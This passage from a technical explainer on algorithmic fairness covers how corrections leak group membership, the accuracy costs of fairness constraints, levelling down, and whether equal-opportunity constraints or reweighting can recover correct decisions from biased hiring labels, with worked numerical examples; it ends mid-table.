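where a is the person's group, coded 0 or 1, ā is its average, and w is the difference between the groups' averages for that feature. The corrected features have no linear correlation with A.

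The correction made TabPFN less fair when it predicted whether people in Alabama census records earned at least $50,000. The gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions rose from 14.2 points to 26.8. TabPFN could predict a person's sex with 77% accuracy from the original features and 100% accuracy from the corrected ones.

The correction leaks A because it shifts each group by a different amount. Suppose men work 3.7 hours a week more than women on average, and the groups are the same size. The correction subtracts 1.85 from each man's hours and adds 1.85 to each woman's, so a 40-hour week becomes 38.15 for a man and 41.85 for a woman. The averages now match, but if everyone originally reported whole hours, the decimals reveal each person's sex. TabPFN can use this pattern, although a linear model cannot. Since sex helps to predict recorded income, TabPFN's accuracy rose from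 80.8% to 81.4%. The same happened in the two-number example, where LEACE left group 0 at 0.95 and group 1 at 1.05.

The correction made A fully recoverable in all eight datasets, but the gap in positive predictions clearly grew in only four and hardly changed or fell slightly in the others. Correcting only the example records and leaving the new cases unchanged worked better. On the income task, this reduced accuracy at predicting sex to 54% and made the predictions fairer than with no correction. Another option, using only example records from which A was hard to predict, cut the gap on the same task to 8.9 points and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

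Newer table models are more accurate but no fairer. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, compared several on 120 census tasks, and the two most accurate were also among the least fair. They pretrained their own model with an adversary, using a randomly chosen feature as A in each synthetic table. Their model reduced unfairness by 32–75% and accuracy by 2–11% compared with the strongest standard table model.

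### Fine-tuning on an institution's own decisions

An employer with an archive could fine-tune a language model on it, training the model further until its answers match the raters' verdicts. Karvonen and Marks did not test their edit on such a model, and neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues audited one. Results for a released model may not carry over to a fine-tuned one, because post-training had a large effect on how models treated the groups.

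Fine-tuning could also teach a model the raters' errors in a form that these audits would miss. The audits measured how models respond to direct signals of group membership, such as a name or a stated race. A fine-tuned model might give the same answer whatever the name and still mark down everyone from the north of the city, where most of group 1 lives. Karvonen and Marks's edit covered colleges with a well-known link to race, but a link between postcode and race in one city is much more obscure, and a direction computed from synthetic examples might not capture it. The employer could compute new directions from its own archive after fine-tuning, but linear erasure could then equalise the average scores and still leave the raters' 50% and 40% in place.

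Researchers could test this by repeating Ceccon and colleagues' experiment with a language model. They would flip a known share of one group's positive labels, fine-tune the model on the altered labels, edit its activations, and compare its decisions with the original labels.

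## How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Most of the corrections described so far made predictions fit past records less well. Some loss is unavoidable when base rates differ between groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum error for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity in this case.

### A lower limit on error

Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates:

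Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

Err₀ is the share of group 0 for whom the prediction differs from the recorded outcome, and p₀ is that group's base rate.

To see why, take a group of 1,000 people with 500 positives, and suppose the classifier accepts 450. It must get at least 50 people wrong, however well it chooses, because it accepts 50 too few. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate. Parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, r, so

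Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The last step holds because going from p₀ to p₁ by way of r cannot be shorter than going directly.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference or more. The limit applies to every algorithm, including any classifier trained on a fair representation. It weights both groups equally, so the overall error rate can still be low if most of the mistakes fall on a small group. If the groups' acceptance rates differ by g, the limit falls to |p₀ − p₁| − g. Equalized odds lets acceptance rates differ by as much as the base rates do, so the limit can fall to zero when an encoder aligns the groups within each outcome, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

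In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the limit under parity is 19.7 percentage points. They trained a network against an adversary and gradually increased the adversary's weight:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
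| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The uncorrected network's error rates already added up to more than the theorem's lower limit, so under the theorem, parity did not have to increase the error here. In practice, closing most of the gap added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points and hardly reduced the gap further.

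### Errors against the records and errors against the truth

The recorded base rates in the hiring archive are 0.50 and 0.40, so under parity the two groups' error rates on these records must add up to at least 0.10. Suppose an employer interviews exactly the 1,000 people who are truly qualified, 500 from each group. According to the records, this employer makes no mistakes in group 0 and 100 in group 1, so its error rates add up to 0.10, the minimum. In fact it makes no mistakes, which is possible under parity because the true base rates are equal.

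Another employer could interview 400 people from each group, all of whom the raters had passed. This also satisfies parity, and the error rates on the records again add up to 0.10. But this employer turns away 100 qualified people in each group, whereas the first employer, with the same score on the records, makes no mistakes.

An employer who copied the raters would score 100% on the records and 95% against the truth. Switching from the raters' decisions to the correct ones would therefore look like a loss of 5 points of accuracy when it was really a gain of 5. A measured cost of fairness is a loss of agreement with whatever labels the auditor used. (Whether a fairness constraint would lead training to the correct decisions is a separate question.)

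### Why hiding group membership can't help on the same data

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved more generally that no fair representation can be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. They call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if it keeps everything in the features that helps to predict the outcome in the test data.

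The proof separates features related to the outcome, such as the appearance of a skin lesion, from features related to the group, such as skin colour. It assumes that a well-trained ordinary model keeps whatever helps it predict the recorded outcome and ignores the rest. It then has three steps:

1. If the representation is effective, the ordinary model used group features, so those features must have improved predictions in the training data.
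2. If the representation is harmless, losing the group features costs nothing, so they must not improve predictions in the test data.
3. Both cannot be true if the two sets of data have the same distribution.

This covers more cases than Zhao and Gordon's limit. Group features can improve predictions because base rates differ, the groups' outcomes were labelled differently, or a disease looks different in each group. But the proof doesn't show how much accuracy will fall, and losing the information may not change any decisions. When the encoder hid addresses in the hiring archive, every qualified applicant got the same score. On new records from the same raters, the mean squared error for qualified applicants would rise from 0.086 to 0.090. A cut-off of 0.5 would still accept them all, and the lost information had only helped to predict the raters' mistakes.

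Most researchers test their methods by splitting one dataset at random, which gives the training and test data the same distribution. This kind of test cannot show that hiding group membership improves accuracy. Jones and colleagues looked for such an improvement by creating a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on.

They used five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, with age, sex, race or skin type as the protected attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased, then biased one group's training data by removing some patients, corrupting images or changing labels. In 660 training runs, they trained ordinary models and models that hid group membership, and they tested every model on unaltered data.

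When the training data was also unaltered, hiding group membership either reduced accuracy or made almost no difference. When the images were corrupted, hiding it improved accuracy for the affected group if group membership was easy to detect from the images. It helped little when patients were missing or labels were wrong. Where group membership was hard to detect, hiding it made predictions substantially worse for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that in these cases the features that reveal the group are entangled with those that reveal the disease, so removing one damages the other.

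The poor result with wrong labels is discouraging for an employer with biased hiring records. In the hiring example, the test result and the address are separate features, so an encoder can easily drop one and keep the other, but real features may be harder to separate.

Label bias may also do less harm where hiding the group works badly. Ceccon and colleagues found that flipped labels did the most damage where the group was easy to identify, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports the same pattern in these image collections. A classifier identified the group with scores from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays, where 0.5 is chance. When Jones and Glocker mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount only where the score was above 0.9.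 A model that can't tell the groups apart has to use one rule for everyone, so the correct labels in one group largely make up for the wrong labels in the other.

Jones and Glocker also describe a "no fair lunch" problem, in which the same records can fit opposite explanations and a correction that suits one can be wrong for another. For example, if the raters in the hiring archive had been right about everyone, the encoder would have discarded real information.

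### How to read a frontier

Researchers often plot many classifiers with accuracy on one axis and the gap between groups on the other. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The classifiers that no other classifier dominates form the accuracy-fairness frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. An employer whose classifier is not on the frontier could switch to one that improves accuracy or fairness without reducing the other. Along the frontier, narrowing the gap between groups lowers accuracy, and the slope shows how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in the gap.

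Suppose each group in the hiring archive falls into five bands of 200 people, whose true probabilities of being qualified are 0.95, 0.75, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05. The raters' errors lower the recorded probabilities for group 1 to 0.76, 0.60, 0.44, 0.16 and 0.04. The employer interviews the best bands in each group and turns away the rest:

| Interviews in groups 0 and 1 | Gap in interview rates | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy against the truth |
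|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 20 points | 77.2% | 79.0% |
| 400 and 400 | 0 points | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| 600 and 600 | 0 points | 76.0% | 80.0% |

Measured against the historical records, the frontier runs from interviewing 600 people from group 0 and 400 from group 1 to interviewing 400 from each, so closing the 20-point gap lowers accuracy by one point. Interviewing 600 from each group looks like a poor choice, because interviewing 400 from each gives the same gap with slightly higher accuracy. Measured against the truth, however, interviewing 600 from each is more accurate than the other two choices and at least as fair. An employer who trusted the recorded frontier would close the gap by interviewing fewer people from group 0, which would benefit nobody in group 1.

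Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved that when a single measure of fairness compares the groups, every point on the frontier applies a separate cut-off for each group to the true probability of the outcome. Under demographic parity, if an employer interviews someone with a probability of 0.55 and turns away someone from the same group with 0.75, swapping them leaves the gap in interview rates between groups unchanged and improves the expected accuracy. The employer can keep making such swaps until, within each group, everyone above some cut-off has an interview and nobody below it does.

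This also lets an auditor draw the frontier by trying every pair of cut-offs, calculating accuracy and the gap for each, and discarding the dominated pairs. The calculation requires only the distribution of probabilities in each group, so the auditor doesn't need a good prediction for each person. But the theorem does not cover equalized odds, which requires two equalities at once.

### What happens in practice

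The cost can be very small when an institution has few places to give. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings, three of them projects with government agencies:

| Setting | Purpose of the model | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | choose 500 people at risk of returning to jail for mental health outreach | race and ethnicity |
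| San Jose, California | choose blocks of flats for safety inspections | richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | choose 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out for support | pupils old for their year, and others |
| DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site | choose 1,000 school appeals that may miss their targets | richer and poorer schools |

They used a separate cut-off for each group to equalise true positive rates, while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs on earlier data and tested them on later data, as an agency would have to do. In Johnson County, where the models predicted who would return to jail, the true positive rate before adjustment was 40–100% higher for white people than for Black people. The adjusted cut-offs made the rates nearly equal. In all four settings, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome changed by less than one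 percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps explain this. When there are only 500 places, people just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it, so swapping them reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect larger losses where places are plentiful, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. The Kansas result shows a small loss in predicting jail bookings, but bookings depend partly on policing, so the loss in finding people who need care may not be small.

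Separate cut-offs also compare well with more complicated methods. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, with and without fairness methods such as Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. They judged fairness by equalized odds, mostly across four racial groups in American census data.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two faults. Researchers often compared a method that allowed a small gap between groups with cut-offs that allowed none. They also started from different underlying models, so a new method could win simply because its scores were better. To correct the second fault, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each model by choosing the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. They then took the most accurate of these unprocessed models and adjusted its cut-offs to meet each permitted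 gap in turn.

On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Prototypes could produce very fair predictions, but those predictions were much less accurate. Some fairness methods unexpectedly helped to produce better scores. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate unprocessed model had been trained with one.

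The result is strong evidence for ordinary tables of data, where standard algorithms probably come close to the best possible scores. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Separate cut-offs also require knowing each person's group, and an employer may not be allowed to use that information.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2026 text, still holds that methods which build fairness into training typically achieve the best trade-off. Wilms and Heitz compared one such method with separate cut-offs for each sex on Adult, and the cut-offs were clearly better. They had the advantage of using sex, which the other method never received. But they were also better at the point of highest accuracy, where the best cut-off is the same for both groups and knowing a person's sex doesn't help. When the other method reduced the gap, it in effect lowered the cut-off for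 one group and raised it for the other, presumably by using proxies for sex. This is only one example, but it suggests that methods which look very different may make similar decisions.

### When equality makes people worse off

A classifier can satisfy a fairness criterion by treating the better-off group worse without helping the other group, which is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects that many fairness measures encourage levelling down because they depend only on the difference between groups. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default" and argues that researchers rarely collect the evidence needed to justify making anyone worse off.

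Requiring exact equalized odds can directly cause levelling down, because a model that works better for one group may have to make more mistakes for that group. Cruz and Hardt explain that this can mean replacing some of the model's predictions with random ones. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that adjusting cut-offs met the fairness constraint but reduced performance by 5.7 percentage points overall and by 3.2 points for the worst-off subgroup. A method can therefore lie on the frontier without helping any group.

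Wilms and Heitz give a more disturbing example, which can be pictured as a treatment that helps sick patients and harms healthy ones. In their invented population, the way to bring the groups' average benefit close together with the smallest loss in performance was to withhold the treatment from the members of one group most likely to need it.

Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. Meta changed how it delivers advertisements as part of a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced differences between groups but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's targets did not prevent this because they set no minimum for the total number of people reached.

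Levelling down may be less common in tabular data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, which gave 256 comparisons with uncorrected models. The disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions rose significantly in 64% of the comparisons and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with studies of images and text in which accuracy fell for every group.

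Part of the contrast may come from Chen and colleagues counting positive predictions as benefits, even when they were wrong. This is reasonable for an interview, but less so for a loan that the borrower can't repay.

Other replies change the goal. Cruz and Hardt show that allowing a small gap between groups can remove the need for random decisions, and in one of their examples 5 percentage points was enough. Some medical researchers have given up on equality between groups and instead try to make predictions as accurate as possible for the group whose predictions are worst. A designer can also require that no group does worse than it would without the correction. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by applying the best of their eight methods only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains and the other group lost nothing. Overall accuracy was about the same as when they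 applied the method to everyone, and the overall rate of positive predictions was about one percentage point higher.

In the hiring example, this rule would favour interviewing 600 people from each group over 400. The rule has to protect people's interviews, not the accuracy measured on the records. Raising group 1's interviews from 400 to 600 lowers its recorded accuracy from 74.4% to 72.0%, so an auditor might conclude that the change had harmed the group, even though its true accuracy rises from 78.0% to 80.0%.

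The rule also requires 200 extra interviews. If the employer can give only 1,000, equalizing the rates means moving 100 interviews from group 0 to group 1, which leaves the people who lose them worse off. In the records, this appears to replace 55 qualified people with 44, but each set of 100 people actually contains about 55 who are qualified.

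## Can fairness constraints recover the truth from biased labels?

When the records are wrong, better decisions can look less accurate. A learning algorithm has only those records to learn from, but Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, an equal opportunity constraint still leads it to the better decisions, even when most of one group's positive examples are mislabeled.

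### How the model corrupts the records

Blum and Stangl start from the best classifier, meaning the rule that makes the fewest mistakes about the true outcome Y* given the features. It can use group membership, and the two groups may need different rules. Their model then produces an archive in three steps:

1. Each person's true outcome differs from the best classifier's prediction with probability η, which is below one half. This noise is irreducible, because nothing in the features explains it.
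2. Some members of group 1 go missing from the archive. A qualified member stays in with probability β₊ and an unqualified member with probability β₋.
3. Among the qualified members of group 1 who remain, raters mark a share ν as unqualified. They never make the opposite mistake.

Group 0's records stay correct. The model also assumes that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, so the true base rates are equal. Apart from the label, nothing about a person affects whether their record goes missing or their label gets flipped.

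### Recovery in the hiring archive

In the original hiring archive, the raters failed 100 of group 1's 500 qualified members. Suppose instead that they had failed 300, or 60% (ν = 0.6 in the model), that the features identify qualified people perfectly (η = 0), and that nobody is missing.

A qualified member of group 1 now has only a 40% chance of a positive label. The table shows how many decisions disagree with the records under each of four possible rules.

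| Rule | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 | Total | Recorded true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept exactly the qualified | 0 | 300 | 300 | 100% and 100% |
| Accept the qualified in group 0 only | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100% and 0% |
| Reject everyone | 500 | 200 | 700 | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 500 | 800 | 1,300 | 100% and 100% |

Training without a constraint picks the second rule, which rejects all of group 1. That rule violates equal opportunity because it accepts every recorded positive in group 0 and none in group 1. To reject group 1 under the constraint, an employer would have to reject group 0 as well, where the labels are correct, and that would add 500 errors. Among the rules that satisfy equal opportunity, the correct one therefore makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels.

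In general, if r is group 1's share of the population, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best classifier makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone would, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. In the archive, the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1.0, matching the table's margins of 400 and 1,000 errors.

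The proof has three steps. First, the best classifier passes the equal opportunity test on the records, because the recorded positives in group 1 are a random sample of that group's qualified members, so the true positive rate measured on them is correct. Second, any other classifier that passes the test can be replaced, without adding recorded errors, by a rule that either rejects some people the best classifier accepts or accepts some it rejects, but not both, and that differs from the best classifier by the same amount in both groups. Third, recorded errors change linearly with the size of that difference, so the minimum must lie at one end, which leaves only the best classifier, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone as candidates. In the archive, for example, accepting a share t of the qualified people in each group gives 700 − 400t errors, which is lowest at t = 1.

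### When rejecting everyone wins

Recovery can fail when the features are poor. If the flip rate is still 60% but η is 0.3, the best classifier accepts 500 people from each group, of whom 350 are qualified, and rejects another 150 who are qualified.

The classifier makes 300 errors in group 0. In group 1, it accepts 500 people, of whom only 140 have positive labels, and rejects 60 people with positive labels, so it makes 360 + 60 = 420 recorded errors. The total is 720. Rejecting everyone gives 500 + 200 = 700 errors and also satisfies equal opportunity, so constrained training produces a classifier that rejects everyone.

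Recovery also depends on the groups' relative sizes. With perfect features and 60% of labels flipped, it fails once group 1 is more than five times as large as group 0, because group 0's correct labels no longer outweigh the wrong ones. If group 1 makes up at most a third of the population and η is below one quarter, the best classifier is recovered however many people are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain.

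Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also studied repeated bias. For example, suppose η is 0.2 and a second panel wrongly fails 60% of the qualified members of group 1 whom the first panel passed. The best classifier makes fewer errors than rejecting everyone after the first panel (580 against 700), but more after the second (652 against 580).

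### Which criteria rule out the right answer

A fairness constraint can't recover the best classifier if that classifier violates the constraint on the recorded labels. This happens with equalized odds when labels are flipped, because qualified people whom the raters failed count as false positives when the classifier accepts them. In the harsher archive, the best classifier's recorded false positive rate is 300/800, or 37.5%, in group 1 and zero in group 0.

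To satisfy equalized odds with the fewest recorded errors, the employer would accept all 1,000 qualified people and about 188 unqualified members of group 0, chosen at random. These extra acceptances help nobody in group 1 and only raise group 0's false positive rate to a figure that results from the raters' mistakes.

Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations with flipped labels as with missing people. This seems wrong when flipped labels are the only fault in the data. Changing a label doesn't change who is in the archive, so the best classifier still accepts 50% of each group and satisfies parity. It also has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies parity. This is consistent with Sharma and Deshpande's result that, with perfect features and no missing people, parity recovers the best classifier whenever 2rν is below 1. Here 2rν is 0.6.

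Parity does fail when people are missing. Suppose every label is correct, but half of group 1's qualified members never made it into the archive, leaving 250 qualified and 500 unqualified people. The best classifier accepts a third of this group and half of group 0, so parity rules it out. The cheapest rule that satisfies parity accepts 125 unqualified members of group 1. (Sharma and Deshpande's formula would wrongly count this case as a success, because it assumes that the mix of features within each group stays the same.)

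| Does the best classifier pass the test on the records? | Flipped labels only | Missing people only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | yes | yes | yes |
| Equalized odds | no | yes | no |
| Demographic parity | yes | no | usually not |

An employer who knows that the records are biased, but not how, therefore has a reason to prefer equal opportunity.

### What happens to people near the cut-off

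Sharma and Deshpande's proof gives a clearer picture of why recovery works. If q is a person's true probability of a positive outcome, the recorded probability in group 1 is

(1 − ν)q / [(1 − c)q + c], where c = β₋/β₊.

This lowers or raises scores but never changes their order within the group. Since the most accurate fair classifier applies a separate cut-off to each group, the constraint only has to move group 1's cut-off back to a suitable place. This is easy in Blum and Stangl's model because everyone's true probability is either η or 1 − η, and any cut-off in the wide gap between the two gives the right decisions. The same inequalities guarantee recovery even if the noise varies from person to person, provided that it never exceeds the η in those inequalities and the base rates stay equal.

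Such a gap is rare among real applicants. Suppose each group has the five bands of 200 people used to draw the accuracy-fairness frontier, with true probabilities of 0.95, 0.75, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05, and the flip rate is the original 20%. The best classifier accepts the top three bands, or 600 people, from each group. It satisfies equal opportunity on the records and makes 480 recorded errors. Accepting only the top two bands from each group also satisfies equal opportunity on the records, but makes 476 recorded errors.

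With constrained training, the employer would therefore interview 400 people from each group. As with parity on these records, it would treat the groups equally only by turning away 200 people from group 0 whom it should have interviewed.

Sharma and Deshpande found a weaker guarantee for data like this. They consider a classifier that can abstain on uncertain cases, such as anyone with a true probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If this classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, and the usual inequalities hold, constrained training makes the same decisions about those people. In the example, constrained training gets the top two and bottom two bands right, but the guarantee doesn't cover the band at 0.55. This is much weaker than full recovery, because borderline applicants are the most likely to lose an interview because of a biased label.

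### Unequal base rates and selective mistakes

Equal opportunity can allow recovery even when base rates differ between groups. Suppose only 400 members of group 1 were qualified and the features identified them perfectly. The best classifier would still accept every recorded positive in both groups. If 60% of those 400 members' labels were flipped, it would make 240 errors against the recorded labels, compared with 660 for rejecting everyone.

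Noise changes this. Suppose η is 0.2, and the best classifier accepts 500 people from group 0 and 300 from group 1. It finds 400 of the 500 qualified people in group 0, or 80%, but only 240 of the 380 in group 1, or 63%. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match, so it rules out this classifier even if every label is correct. With 60% of group 1's positive labels flipped, the way to satisfy the constraint with the least loss of accuracy is to keep the right rule for group 1 and reject about 105 people in group 0 whom the best classifier would accept, about 84 of them qualified.

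The assumption that raters make their mistakes at random is probably the most fragile. Suppose 300 of the 500 qualified members of group 1 went to a particular college, and the raters failed all of them and nobody else. The archive has the same totals as before, but a classifier can now copy the raters exactly by rejecting group 1's graduates of that college. It makes no recorded errors and has a recorded true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and the constraint doesn't rule it out.

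Parity would rule this classifier out but wouldn't reliably lead to the best one. A classifier that accepts 200 people from each group, all with positive labels, makes 300 recorded errors. The best classifier makes the same number, so minimizing recorded errors during training wouldn't favor it.

Equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier when the raters' mistakes follow a milder pattern. If the raters failed 300 of the 400 qualified northerners in group 1 and none of the 100 qualified southerners, a classifier could accept the southerners and reject the northerners. It would then accept half of the group's recorded positives, so equal opportunity would require it to reject half of the qualified people in group 0. It would make 350 errors on the recorded labels, against 300 for the best classifier. Random mistakes are sufficient for the theorem, but its conclusion can sometimes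 hold without them.

### Changing the weights instead

Another approach keeps the labels unchanged but changes how much each record counts in training. Blum and Stangl analyse a simple version that multiplies the weight of group 1's recorded positives so that their weighted share matches group 0's. In the harsher archive, group 1 has 200 recorded positives and 800 recorded negatives, so the multiplier is 4. Among the qualified members of group 1, the recorded positives then have a total weight of 800 and the recorded negatives 300, so the model accepts the qualified members.

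This method works when labels are flipped, but it can fail when people are also missing. In an example from Blum and Stangl, scaled up to 1,000 members of group 1, 250 members are qualified. If raters flip half of the positive labels and two thirds of the unqualified members go missing, the archive contains 500 people, 125 of them with positive labels. That is 25%, the same as the true base rate, so the method makes no correction. But half of the qualified people in the archive have negative labels, so a model that rejects the whole group would match the records as well as one that accepts exactly the qualified people.

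Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed an algorithm that finds the weights by trial and error. For demographic parity, with group 1 as the protected group, it works as follows:

1. Give every record the same weight, set a number λ to zero, and train an ordinary classifier.
2. Calculate Δ, the acceptance rate in group 1 minus the acceptance rate overall.
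3. Replace λ with λ − sΔ, where s is a chosen step size. If the classifier accepts too few people from group 1, Δ is negative and λ rises.
4. Give each recorded positive in group 1 the weight e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and each recorded negative the weight 1/(1 + e^λ). Everyone in group 0 gets the weight ½.
5. Retrain with the new weights and go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In the harsher archive, the first classifier accepts half of group 0 and nobody from group 1, so Δ is −0.25. With a step size of 1, λ becomes 0.25, which gives positive labels in group 1 a weight of 0.56 and negative labels a weight of 0.44. The qualified members of group 1 have 200 positive labels and 300 negative ones, so the weighted totals are 112 and 131, and the classifier still rejects them. After another round, λ is 0.5 and the totals are 125 and 113, so the classifier accepts every qualified member of group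 1. Δ is then zero, and the weights stop changing.

For equal opportunity, the algorithm compares recorded true positive rates instead of acceptance rates. Equalized odds needs separate values of λ for positives and negatives.

The theory behind the weights assumes a rater who tries to be accurate but is prejudiced. Of all the labellings with a given amount of bias, the rater's is the closest to the truth in KL divergence. The rater therefore multiplies the true odds of a positive label by a constant for each group. If that constant is one half in group 1, a true probability of 0.60 falls to 0.43, but 0.95 falls only to 0.90, so prejudice harms borderline candidates most. This seems more realistic than Blum and Stangl's random flips, which would affect the strongest candidates just as often.

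Jiang and Nachum proved that with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, except that some kinds of people count for more. In this example, those weights are 2/3 for positives and 1/3 for negatives. The weighted labels are again 60% positive for people at 0.60 and 95% positive for people at 0.95, but each person at 0.95 counts about a third more than each person at 0.60. Jiang and Nachum argue that under mild conditions this shift doesn't make the final classifier unfair. They preferred weights to corrected labels partly because changing labels could count as training on falsified data, which might be illegal.

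Reweighting also succeeds in the five-band example, where the equal opportunity constraint failed. Members of group 1 with a true probability of 0.55 have a recorded probability of 0.44. The algorithm raises λ until the classifier accepts them, and then both groups get 600 interviews. It does not reduce group 0's interviews, because only group 1's weights favour one label over the other. Training with the constraint finds the classifier that satisfies equality with the least error on the recorded labels, whereas the weights reflect a belief about whose labels are wrong. If that belief is false and the 0.44 is accurate, the algorithm will make the same change and accept people it should have rejected.

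### Injecting bias into real data

Researchers can test these methods on real records by adding a known bias to the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, did this with Blum and Stangl's model on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records and a synthetic dataset. They removed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive examples, negative examples or both, and separately flipped up to 90% of its positive labels. They then trained a range of standard fairness methods on the resulting 110 versions of each dataset.

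Many of the methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased. Plain logistic regression was fairly stable, and it was often fairer than methods designed for fairness. Three methods held up well:

- an older reweighting method, which gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than expected;
- Jiang and Nachum's algorithm;
- exponentiated gradient, which enforces a fairness constraint by mixing several classifiers at random.

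A version of exponentiated gradient without the random mixing was very unstable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help when data is biased.

Two of the three stable methods aimed for equalized odds, which rules out the best classifier when labels are flipped. This doesn't contradict the theory, because "stable" only means that a method's error and unfairness changed little as the bias grew, which can happen without recovering the best classifier.

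Sharma and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the older reweighting method when people are missing from the data, but it is very loose. Even with unlimited data and equal numbers in every combination of group and label, it only limits the error to 16 times that of the best classifier. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, that limit is 160%, which every classifier meets.

Ceccon and colleagues found that flipping 20% of labels widened the gap in true positive rates on several datasets, and they also tested more extreme bias. When they flipped 80% of women's positive labels in Adult, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.52. In the chest X-rays, it rose from 0.01 to 0.40. In COMPAS, where the features reveal race less clearly, the gap was 0.17 with no flips and 0.15 when they flipped every positive label in the disadvantaged group. The gap stayed small on datasets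 like this because the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too, so the model missed more people in both groups.

They also compared training on the mislabelled group with leaving it out. With 20% of labels flipped, leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight tasks, although most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Leaving the group out can work when the same rule is best for both groups, as in the hiring archive. The recovery theorem is more useful when the groups need different rules. Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" for each dataset, with measures of representation, label bias and proxies, to help predict when a fairness method is worth using.

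A small set of trustworthy labels can also guide the weights. In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested gender prediction on three collections of face photographs, to which they added label bias using a scheme from Wick, Tristan and colleagues (2019). The 2025 method learns a weight for each training photograph, favouring those that agree with a small, fair reference set. It also pulls the models and weights learned for different groups towards each other.

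The table compares ordinary training with one version of this method at the higher of two bias levels.

| Photographs | Accuracy, ordinary and reweighted | Equal opportunity gap, ordinary and reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| LFW-A | 82.1%, 85.9% | 0.19, 0.05 |
| FairFace | 65.6%, 66.2% | 0.40, 0.35 |
| UTKFace | 77.0%, 78.7% | 0.29, 0.31 |

Accuracy improved on all three collections, but the gap shrank substantially on only one. On LFW-A, Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the reference set with predictions from CLIP, a pretrained image model. The gap was then 0.10, about half the gap under ordinary training. An employer could use this approach only with a pretrained model free of the raters' prejudice.

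## How can anyone tell that a label is biased, and what can replace it?

Constraints and reweighting can help when an employer knows roughly what kind of mistake the raters made. The employer cannot learn this from the archive, because biased labels and a real difference between groups can produce identical records. In the first table, the raters wrongly failed 100 qualified members of group 1.

| Biased raters | Truly qualified | Wrongly failed | Recorded as qualified |
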